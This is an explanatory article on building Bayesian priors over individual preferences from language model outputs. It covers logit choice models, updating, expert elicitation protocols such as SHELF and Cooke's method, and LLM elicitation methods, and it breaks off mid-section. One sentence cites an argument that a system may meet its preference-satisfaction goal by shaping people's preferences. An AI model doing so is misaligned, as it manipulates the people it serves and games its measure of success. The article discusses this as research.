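# Using language model outputs as priors for inferring individual human preferences

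## How a person's preferences are inferred from a few choices

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person chooses, rates or says. Economists and market researchers have used it for decades, mostly to forecast demand, and software that acts for individuals now needs it too. Suppose an assistant has to book a journey between two Swiss cities for a new user whose choices it has never seen. The train takes two hours and costs 80 francs; a hired car takes three hours and costs 50. The assistant has to guess whether saving an hour is worth 30 francs to this person. Bayesian statistics makes the guess explicit as a *prior*, a probability distribution over what the person may want, set before seeing any of their answers. A language model can supply a prior because the huge amount of text it was trained on includes a good deal about what people of various kinds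 will pay for and put up with.

The problem matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because an agent with no aims of its own can still go wrong when its user hasn't managed to say what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Their experiment had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 similar choices. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. The gap is small. More striking is that two observed choices were enough to match the instructions. (The agent was itself a language model, so it presumably brought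 some knowledge of how people treat lotteries to those two choices.)

### Utility and the choice model

*Utility* is a number for how good an option is for a particular person. Choice modellers build it up from the option's attributes, such as time and cost, and give each attribute a *coefficient*: how much one unit of it adds to the option's value for that person, or takes away. In the notation of Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, the utility of option $j$ for person $i$ in choice $t$ is

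$$U_{ijt} = x_{ijt}^{\top}\beta_i + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $x_{ijt}$ lists the option's attributes, $\beta_i$ lists the person's coefficients, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is a random term for everything the analyst cannot see, from a dislike of tunnels to a bad night's sleep. A *choice model* turns utilities into probabilities. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the person takes the option with the highest utility, the probability of choosing $j$ from $J$ options is

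$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(x_{ijt}^{\top}\beta_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{J}\exp(x_{ilt}^{\top}\beta_i)}$$

This is the multinomial logit model. According to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), Luce first derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone, and McFadden showed in 1974 that it holds only if the unseen part of utility has this kind of distribution. With two options, A and B, whose visible utilities are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the formula shrinks to

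$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(V_A - V_B))}$$

Statisticians know this form as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference in utility counts.

Two invented travellers weigh time and cost differently. The first cares more about time, with coefficients of −2 per hour and −0.02 per franc. For this traveller, the hour saved by taking the train adds 2 units of utility and the extra 30 francs subtract 0.6, so the train has a net advantage of 1.4 and a 0.80 probability of being chosen. The second cares more about cost, with coefficients of −0.4 per hour and −0.06 per franc. For this traveller, the train has a net disadvantage of 1.4 and a 0.20 probability of being chosen. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the amount each would pay to save an hour, which is 100 francs for the first traveller and just under 7 for the second.

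The size of the coefficients matters as well as their ratio. Doubling both of the first traveller's coefficients leaves the rate at 100 francs an hour but raises the probability of choosing the train from 0.80 to 0.94. The size measures how consistently a person follows their own trade-offs, and a source of priors can be badly wrong about this even if it gets the trade-off right.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, uses the same two-option formula. It usually fits a single reward function (a utility function over answers) to everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when people differ, pooling their comparisons is also an assumption about social choice, about whose preferences count. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference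 Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person a separate reward function and tries to infer a newcomer's from a small number of comparisons, which is the same problem as inferring a traveller's preferences from a few choices of journey.

All of this assumes that $\beta_i$ stays fixed while the learner estimates it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences during an interaction, so a system that scores well on satisfying those preferences may have done so by shaping them. This objection is strongest when a system interacts with someone for months. For a choice between a train and a car this afternoon, a fixed $\beta_i$ seems an acceptable simplification.

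### Updating on a choice

Write $D$ for the choices a learner has observed so far. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

$$p(\beta_i \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \beta_i)\, p(\beta_i)$$

The last factor is the prior. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed choices given a particular set of coefficients, which we get by multiplying the choice model's logit probabilities for each choice. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution over coefficients given those choices. The sign $\propto$ means that the products of likelihood and prior must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

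Suppose the assistant's prior puts 0.8 on the time-minded traveller and 0.2 on the cost-minded one, and the new user then picks the car.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of picking the car | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Cares about cost | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

After one car trip, the two candidates are equally probable, and the assistant's forecast that the user will take the train has fallen from 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to 0.50. A second car trip on the same terms would lower the time-minded candidate's probability to 0.2 and raise the other's to 0.8, reversing the starting probabilities. If the user had taken the train at the outset, the time-minded candidate's probability would have risen from 0.8 to 0.94.

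The result depends heavily on how confident the prior was. If the prior assigns 0.99 to the time-minded candidate and 0.01 to the other, the same car trip lowers the time-minded candidate's probability only to 0.96. If the prior assigns 1 and 0, nothing the user does can change those probabilities. Likewise, any type of person missing from the list, such as someone who cares about neither time nor cost but hates driving, starts with zero probability and stays there whatever the user chooses.

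The calculation works the same way with more candidates. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in one version of its system, which keeps a probability for each of several types of user and multiplies in the likelihood of every reply. More often, the prior covers a continuous range of coefficients. The logit likelihood then gives no simple formula for the posterior, so the computer has to approximate it. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for pairwise comparisons and notes that a mistaken answer makes the true candidate less probable under Bayes' rule but doesn't rule it out, as it would in methods that eliminate every candidate that conflicts with an answer.

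Before the new traveller answers any questions, there is no likelihood to multiply by the prior, so the posterior equals the prior. This stage is called the *cold start*, and everything the assistant does during it depends on a belief that reflects none of the traveller's own choices. Wang and colleagues observe that the likelihood eventually outweighs the prior as answers come in, but they also stress that people tire of questions and drop out. The assistant may therefore never collect enough answers to overcome a bad prior.

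### Where a prior can come from

An *uninformed prior* needs no data. It centres every coefficient on zero with some fixed spread, written $\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, so a traveller is assumed to be as likely to enjoy paying more as to dislike it. Arcanjo and colleagues tried this prior on Swissmetro, a survey in which Swiss travellers chose among train, car and a proposed magnetic-levitation line. It picked the right option 25.8% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing. The prior is less neutral than it looks, because averaging forecasts over coefficients centred on zero favours options with extreme attributes, and people tend not to want those options.

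A *hierarchical Bayes prior* is a distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu^{\text{pop}}, \Sigma^{\text{pop}})$ fitted jointly to the choices of earlier people who faced the same task. The mean $\mu^{\text{pop}}$ is the average set of coefficients, and the covariance $\Sigma^{\text{pop}}$ describes how much people differ and how their tastes are correlated. The analyst uses this distribution as the prior for a new person and may adjust its mean for their age or income. This is the usual remedy for a cold start when records of earlier choices exist. Those choices must come from the same population, on a comparable task with compatible attributes, and a new product has no such data.

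A language model can guess a person's preferences from only a description of the task and, optionally, of the person. For Swissmetro, Arcanjo and colleagues gave the model a short profile (a woman aged 39 to 54, commuting, second class, no luggage) and asked how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much more she would pay for one mode than another at equal time and cost. They used the replies to set the centre of a prior over logit coefficients and chose the spread themselves. Statisticians have long obtained priors from human experts in a similar way, but under stricter protocols. The quality of the model's guesses varies by task and has to be tested.

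### One person and the population

"Uncertainty" here can mean either how much people differ from one another or how unsure a learner is about one person, and confusing the two makes priors too narrow. *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2012) describes a model of anglers choosing among fishing sites. The coefficient for having a campground at the site had an estimated mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so about 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. These estimates are informative about the population but almost useless for guessing whether a particular angler likes campgrounds.

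A prior for an individual has to cover the variation between people as well as any doubt about the population itself. If the population is normal and only its average is in doubt, the two variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\beta_i) = \text{variance between people} + \text{variance of the estimated average}$$

Suppose a source gives travellers' average value of time as 40 francs an hour, with a standard deviation of 5 for the uncertainty in that average and about 20 for the variation between travellers. The prior for a new traveller should then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 20^2}$, or about 20.6. A prior with a standard deviation of 5 would be correct for the average but would greatly understate the uncertainty about an individual. This mistake is easy to make with a language model, because a question about "a typical commuter" is likely to produce an answer about the average.

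Observing a person's choices reduces the uncertainty about that person's preferences but does not change how much preferences vary between people. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, measured how fast this uncertainty shrinks in simulated data, where they knew each customer's true coefficients. Estimates based only on the population distribution were off by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to about 0.72 after one choice, around 0.45 after ten, and 0.25 after fifty. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the estimates used the true population distribution, which is never known in practice. For real households choosing electricity suppliers, conditioning on each customer's earlier choices raised the average probability assigned to their actual next choice from 0.35 to 0.50. The predictions improved for 260 of 361 customers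 and got worse for the rest. Past choices can mislead, particularly when the next choice involves a trade-off the person has not faced before.

### How much a prior weighs

The *effective sample size* of a prior is the number of real observations that would carry as much information. The simplest case concerns a single probability, say that the new user takes the train on a standard trip. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution over that probability has mean $a/(a+b)$ and an effective sample size of $a+b$. After $n$ trips, $y$ of them by train, the posterior mean is

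$$\frac{a+y}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{y}{n}$$

The posterior mean is an average of the prior's guess and the observed share, weighted by $a+b$ and $n$ respectively. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(1.6, 0.4) both put the chance of the train at 0.8, but the first counts as much as ten observed trips and the second as much as two. If the user then drives three times in a row, the estimate falls to 0.62 under the first prior and 0.32 under the second. Anyone who supplies a guess as a prior therefore also sets its weight, even if unintentionally.

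A prior on logit coefficients can't be converted so exactly into a number of choices. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the prior and likelihood aren't conjugate, reasonable definitions of a prior's effective sample size disagree. For one heavy-tailed prior, they give 33, 67 and 133. Revelt and Train's simulation allows a rough estimate. Ten choices reduced the variance of one customer's coefficients from 1 to 0.33, so precision, the inverse of variance, rose from 1 to about 3, or 0.2 per choice. The population prior therefore held about as much information as five choices. Since that prior described the population exactly, a much stronger prior for one person, whatever its source, would be overconfident unless it was based on real knowledge of that person.

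### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct predictions cannot expose overconfidence, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same whenever the favoured option wins. *Log-loss* can expose it, and is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better. An even split between two options scores 0.693 whichever one the person chooses. A forecast of 0.99 scores 0.01 when right and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, 4.6 when wrong.

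Suppose a user takes the train on 70% of trips. A forecaster who always says 0.7 gets an average log penalty of 0.61, and one who always says 0.9 gets 0.76. The second forecaster is right that this person prefers trains, but would have had a lower penalty by always saying 0.5, which expresses no knowledge of the preference. Honest probabilities minimise the expected penalty, a property that statisticians call strict propriety. *Calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true, is a weaker requirement. *RCProb* (2026) warns that a predictor can be well calibrated even when its probabilities are uninformative. For example, giving every traveller the population's average chance of taking the train produces well-calibrated forecasts that don't distinguish one traveller from another.

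## How expert judgement is turned into a probability distribution

Statisticians faced the cold-start problem long before language models existed. A drug company planning the first large trial of a medicine has no results from that trial, and a health ministry planning for 2035 has no data from that year. Statisticians usually handle this with *elicitation*, a procedure for turning what experts know into a probability distribution. Simply asking an expert for a best guess and a margin of error works badly because people rely on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, stay too close to the first number they consider (anchoring), and give ranges that are too narrow. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) reviews decades of psychological research on these habits. Elicitation protocols try to counter them by fixing what evidence the experts see, which questions they answer, and in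 what order.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a package of templates, advice and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found some version of SHELF in over half of the publications. SHELF is meant for groups, but it works for a single expert with very little change.

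### SHELF step by step

O'Hagan illustrates the protocol with a July 2014 workshop for a UK Department of Health project. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, had to judge how common long-term illnesses such as diabetes would be in 2035 among people aged 85 and over.

The first step is to choose the quantity the experts will judge. The planners wanted the number of such illnesses, which depends partly on the future population and the current rate of illness. Good data existed for both, so the experts judged only the part that nobody could look up, the percentage change in the rate. They all had to agree on an exact definition, since otherwise each might have answered a slightly different question.

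The organisers also prepare an *evidence dossier*, a single document of the relevant data, which the experts read and add to before the session. Everyone reviews it again at the session so that half-forgotten studies can get as much weight as recent ones. The experts then learn how to make probability judgements and try a practice question. In 2014 the preparation took the morning, and work on this quantity started at 14:15.

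Next, each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. A *facilitator*, whose expertise is in elicitation, tests the range by asking the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If they would believe the report, their range is too narrow. The software fits a curve to each expert's numbers, and the facilitator shows all the curves to the group before discussion starts. The experts then explain their reasons, citing the dossier where they can, while the facilitator invites quieter experts to speak and stops anyone from prevailing by repeating themselves.

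The experts agree on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after seeing their separate judgements and hearing the whole argument. They don't have to share the same beliefs themselves, and they seldom do. The observer would see some merit in every opinion but give more weight to the better-argued ones. O'Hagan reports never having seen a group fail to agree on such a view. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) reports more difficulty at GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company that applied SHELF to more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Some experts there couldn't put their own beliefs aside, and others had defensible differences. The statisticians then wrote two priors and gave the reasons for each, which seems more honest than forcing a compromise.

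For the group judgement, the facilitator usually asks a different kind of question, naming three values and asking what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each. If asked about medians again, the experts would be tempted to haggle over the ones they had already given. The software fits a distribution to the answers, the facilitator tells the experts some of what it implies, and they revise their answers until they can accept the result. The 2014 group rejected one curve because it wasn't skewed, and accepted another that gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, which they judged too unlikely to matter. The completed templates record the arguments but not who made them.

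### Quartiles, tertiles and chips

In the *quartile method*, the expert first gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then gives the two quartiles, which split each half into equally likely parts, so that each of the four parts has a probability of 0.25. The *tertile method* replaces the quartiles with two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. In the *roulette method*, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert distributes chips among them. With 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 0.05.

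None of these methods relies on a 95% interval, and one of O'Hagan's classroom experiments suggests why. People on a training course imagined driving a passenger to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but people seem to interpret a high percentage simply as "very likely", whatever the exact figure. They find it easier to judge whether two outcomes are equally likely.

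Elicitation researchers disagree about whether to use chips. O'Hagan advises against them because people spread them too evenly and like to make a nice shape. In another of his classroom experiments, people forecasting China's Olympic medals gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077, but those who saw that category split in two gave the two halves 0.104 in total. Dallow and colleagues prefer chips. Their company had started with quartiles, and some experts gave numbers that implied U-shaped curves, with the extremes more likely than the middle, which they did not believe. A facilitator who shows experts their curves will catch a misunderstanding of that size, but a slightly flattened histogram is likely to go unnoticed. So quartiles seem better when a facilitator is present, and chips when the expert works alone.

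### A worked example: an hour of a commuter's time

Suppose a transport economist is asked to give a prior to the assistant that books Swiss journeys. The quantity, $X$, is the most francs that a randomly chosen commuter would pay to shorten a journey by an hour. A prior for the average across commuters would be too narrow to describe one commuter.

The economist gives a plausible range of 5 to 120 francs, a median of 30, and quartiles of 18 and 50. A normal distribution suits these numbers badly: the closest one gives a 9% chance that the commuter would pay less than nothing. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of $X$ is normal, excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. It happens to match all three numbers exactly, with

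$$\mu = \ln 30 \approx 3.40, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 50 - \ln 18}{2 \times 0.674} \approx 0.76$$

where 0.674 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal curve and either quartile. The facilitator now reads back a probability that the economist never stated:

$$P(X > 100) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 100 - \ln 30}{0.76}\right) \approx 0.056$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The result means that about one commuter in 18 would pay more than 100 francs. The economist thinks one in 30 is more realistic and lowers the upper quartile to 45 francs. No lognormal curve fits the new numbers exactly, so the software uses the one whose probabilities are closest to the economist's.

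| | First judgement | Revised judgement | Curve fitted to the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Upper quartile | 50 | 45 | 46 |
| Commuters who would pay over 100 francs | 1 in 18 (implied) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 28 |

The economist accepts the fitted curve, which has $\mu \approx 3.37$ and $\sigma \approx 0.68$. Its central 95% interval runs from about 8 to 111 francs, which is wide, as it should be when the person is a stranger. The fit did not use the original plausible range, which was there to make the economist think about the extremes before choosing a middle value.

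A choice model needs a joint distribution over several coefficients, which is much harder to elicit than a distribution over one. A commuter who pays a lot to save time may also care more about comfort, so separate distributions for the two are not enough. SHELF has a template in which experts also give the probability that two quantities are both above their medians or both below. O'Hagan considers methods of this kind unreliable for more than four or five dependent quantities. Elicitors often try to avoid the problem by redefining the quantities so that learning about one would not change the experts' beliefs about another.

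### Tests, anonymous rounds and averages

Cooke's *classical method*, which Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed in 1988, doesn't require experts to agree or even to meet. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of *calibration questions*, typically about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside it. If an expert's intervals are well calibrated, the probability of three or more misses in ten questions is 0.07, four or more is 0.01, and five or more is 0.002.

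The method's *calibration score* extends this idea to four bins: below the 5th percentile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95th percentile, and above it. The expected shares $p_k$ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If $s_k$ is the share of the $N$ true values that actually falls in bin $k$, the analyst computes

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and looks up the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score, so higher is better. A separate *information score* rewards narrow distributions. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight $w_e$, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. The final distribution is the weighted average $f(x) = \sum_e w_e f_e(x)$. Information scores within a study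 usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several powers of ten, so an expert can't gain much weight by being narrow and wrong.

The weights can be very uneven. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. The specialists' scores on 13 calibration questions ranged from less than 0.00000001 to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a plain average of all nine.

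*Delphi* also keeps the experts apart. They fill in a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own, usually by post or online. In the European Food Safety Authority's version, the organisers average the distributions after the last round. The agency's first attempt failed because experts had not read or not understood the emailed instructions. In *IDEA* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, hold a facilitated discussion, and then make a second round of private estimates. The organisers average the second round, sometimes weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions.

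Each protocol makes sense on a particular view of where experts' errors come from.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How one distribution results | Assumed source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Open discussion after private judgements | The group agrees on an impartial observer's view | Overlooked evidence and hasty judgement, which discussion can correct |
| Classical method | None needed | Average weighted by test scores | Lasting differences in how well people state their uncertainty |
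| Delphi | Anonymous summaries only | Usually a plain average | Missing information, and deference to senior or forceful colleagues |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Plain or weighted average | Misread questions and missing information, with some pressure to conform |

When combining experts' judgements by averaging, it is better to average their whole distributions than their percentiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and overlaps neither. Averaging percentiles also makes best guesses less accurate. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, their medians averaged 533. The true figure was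 200, and the median of their averaged distributions was quite close to it. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions and then taking the median. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that the errors in experts' best guesses appear to include such extreme values that their average may never converge, however many experts contribute.

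### How well calibrated experts are

In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. These studies may exaggerate overconfidence, since many asked about populations or the lengths of rivers, and researchers may pick such facts because they are surprising. Applications of the classical method give better evidence because real experts answer questions from their own fields. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 of these applications, with about 320 experts. Only 87 of the experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for attributing a poor result to chance. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 questions, and about three-quarters of the experts still scored below 0.05.

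*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) identifies a flaw in the test. The chi-squared calculation treats the calibration questions as independent, but many studies ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One unexpected recession can then put many true values in the lower tails of an economist's distributions, even if each distribution was reasonable. In Calleo's simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

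The true failure rate is therefore probably lower than three-quarters, but the flaw is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The three studies imply that $T$ is too large by a factor of about 1.6. Dividing $T$ by 1.6 would raise a score of 0.0001 to only about 0.004, so the worst third of experts would still fail unless their questions were much more closely related.

Credentials don't identify the well-calibrated minority. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not performance. The differences between experts do seem to be real, though. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, to see what scores would look like if good and bad answers fell to people at random. By chance alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its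 shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This supports the assumption behind the classical method, that some people are consistently better than others at stating how unsure they are. (The same reasoning can apply to machines: *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses Cooke's weights to combine the answers of several language models.)

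### How the protocols compare

Most studies compare the classical method with a plain average. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an early comparison that favoured the classical method, because it measured success with the method's own score and on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues have since addressed the second problem by setting the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, but Cooke and colleagues still used the method's own score, and the advantage came from narrower distributions. On calibration alone, the plain average did slightly better, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43.

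In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report what they describe as the first direct comparison of the two methods. In March 2019, three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology helped to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They also answered ten questions with known answers about the disease and its diagnosis, first alone and then together in a SHELF discussion. To test the classical method on each question, the statisticians weighted the consultants' individual answers by their performance on the other nine.

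| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical method produced the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best on the two scores that measure the whole distribution. Both beat every individual expert on all three measures. With only three experts and ten questions, the gap between the methods is weak evidence about which is better. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts were seeing the questions for the second time and had a facilitator to explain them. The SHELF distributions were the narrowest, which could mean that the experts had learned from one another or that the group was overconfident.

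Expert 1 gave answers far from the others' on four questions, all of which asked for cases per 100,000 people rather than percentages. The classical method gave this expert no weight. Without those four questions, it would have given Expert 1 a weight of 0.45, the largest of the three. In the discussion, Expert 1's views moved closer to the rest. A conversation can often reveal whether an expert lacks knowledge or has confused the units, a distinction the formula can't make. The review of clinical-trial elicitation found that experts who fill in questionnaires without a statistician's help fairly often answer on the wrong scale.

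### Cost, group pressure and missing tests

Critics' first complaint about these protocols is that they take too much time and too many resources. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) quotes official British guidance that formal elicitation is "costly in time and resource", and aims to provide a less formal substitute. SHELF requires several busy people to be in one place for most of a day, and the classical method requires an analyst who can find good calibration questions in an unfamiliar field.

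A second complaint is about group pressure. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that seeking consensus may produce distributions that are artificially narrow. This is hard to rule out in O'Hagan's own workshop, where the group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put the probability below 0.25. O'Hagan says that the experts defended the figure when challenged, but concedes that the written record doesn't show them doing so.

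The most serious gap is the limited evidence on accuracy. Soares and colleagues compared five protocols and found little or no empirical support for choosing one over another. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, had found much the same for nearly every individual step of elicitation.

O'Hagan answers the objection that elicitation is expensive by pointing out that equally informative experimental data would almost always cost far more. Elicitation can also be simplified: if plenty of data will soon arrive to correct a prior, a quick judgement by one person may be good enough. To guard against group pressure, SHELF has experts give their first judgements privately, so the facilitator can notice when the group claims more certainty than its members had and nothing in the discussion explains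 it. Averaging formulas avoid this pressure, but the experts don't hear one another's reasons, and the resulting distribution doesn't represent any actual person's belief.

O'Hagan largely agrees with the critics about accuracy. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them judge many quantities whose true values later became known. Nobody has run such a test, because specialists are scarce and the quantities they judge often stay unknown for decades. Priors about travellers' preferences would be easier to test, because they can be scored as soon as the traveller makes a choice.

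## Ways of obtaining a distribution from a language model

A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A statistician who wants a prior over people's preferences has to build it from the model's outputs. They can ask the model for the parameters of a distribution, read the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or generate a chain of answers, each prompted by the previous one, until their frequencies stabilize. Researchers have tried these techniques mainly on medical data and everyday quantities, where they could check the results.

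### Asking for a mean and a standard deviation

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, wanted priors for the coefficients of simple medical prediction models. Their prompt describes the task, lists the input features by name, and asks for the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior on each feature's coefficient. Because the wording may affect the answer, they had a model rephrase both halves of the prompt ten times and used all 100 combinations. The prior for a coefficient $\theta$ is the mixture

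$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the answers to prompt $k$, and the weights $\pi_k$ are random numbers that add up to one and favour no prompt on average. Disagreement between prompts widens the mixture. If half the answers put a coefficient at 0.2 and half at 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixture has two humps and a standard deviation of 0.22.

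Capstick and colleagues compared these priors with a standard normal prior, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, on one synthetic and five clinical datasets. The best evidence comes from a private dataset on urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which could not have been in any model's training data. It covers 78 people and 371 labelled days. Priors from all three language models tested gave more accurate predictions than the standard normal at every training size. About 15 labels were enough to match the peak accuracy that the standard normal reached only 220 days later in the study, though Capstick and colleagues converted numbers of labels into days afterwards and did not train on the study's earliest data. Eliciting the priors for all six datasets cost $0.41 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $7.56 with GPT-4-turbo.

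The other datasets gave mixed results. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the standard normal again, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For hypothyroidism, GPT-4-turbo's prior helped at first but was too narrow to adjust enough as data accumulated. The worst result was on the synthetic task, where the true coefficients were 2, −1 and 1. The prompt described the outcome only as linear in three unnamed features, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave the first coefficient a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The true value was more than twelve standard deviations from that mean, and the standard normal did better.

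Newer models seem less prone to inventing knowledge in this way. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) replaced the feature names with meaningless labels, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard normal every time. The paper also used stronger baselines than Capstick and colleagues did, including priors centred on zero whose width adapts to the data. On 18 outside datasets, with 20 observations each, priors from a small Gemini model did better than the best baseline on six, came close on eight, and did clearly worse on four. It may therefore be possible to get some of AutoElicit's advantage over the standard normal without a language model.

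When a language model is asked for a normal prior, the standard deviation it gives is less reliable than the mean. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o for normal priors on 2,096 correlations, and it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases. In a follow-up test, it always answered 100 when asked what sample size it was assuming. With 100 observations and no true correlation, the standard error of a sample correlation is $1/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.1. A model's account of its own answers is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the standard deviation it gave. The 0.1 appears to describe sampling error in an imagined study instead of the uncertainty about the correlation that the question asked for.

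A language model can also write a complete statistical model. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) had Llama 3.3 write 1,024 such models as programs for each of several problems described in plain language, then weighted each program by the probability it gave to the observed data. One problem was to forecast rain from a 22-day record with eight wet days, including the last three. The plain average of the programs' predictions gave a 0.57 chance of rain the next day, while the weighted average gave 0.79, with one program receiving most of the weight. At a cold start there are no data to weight the programs by, so the method gives the plain average. The method also needs programs that run, and on the hardest problem only about 1% did.

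### Reading token probabilities

A model's token probabilities contain more information than the one answer it prints. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, use them in a method called LoID, for Logit-Informed Distributions. They give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and read the probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$ that the next word is "positive" or "negative". The score for that sentence is

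$$\ln \frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

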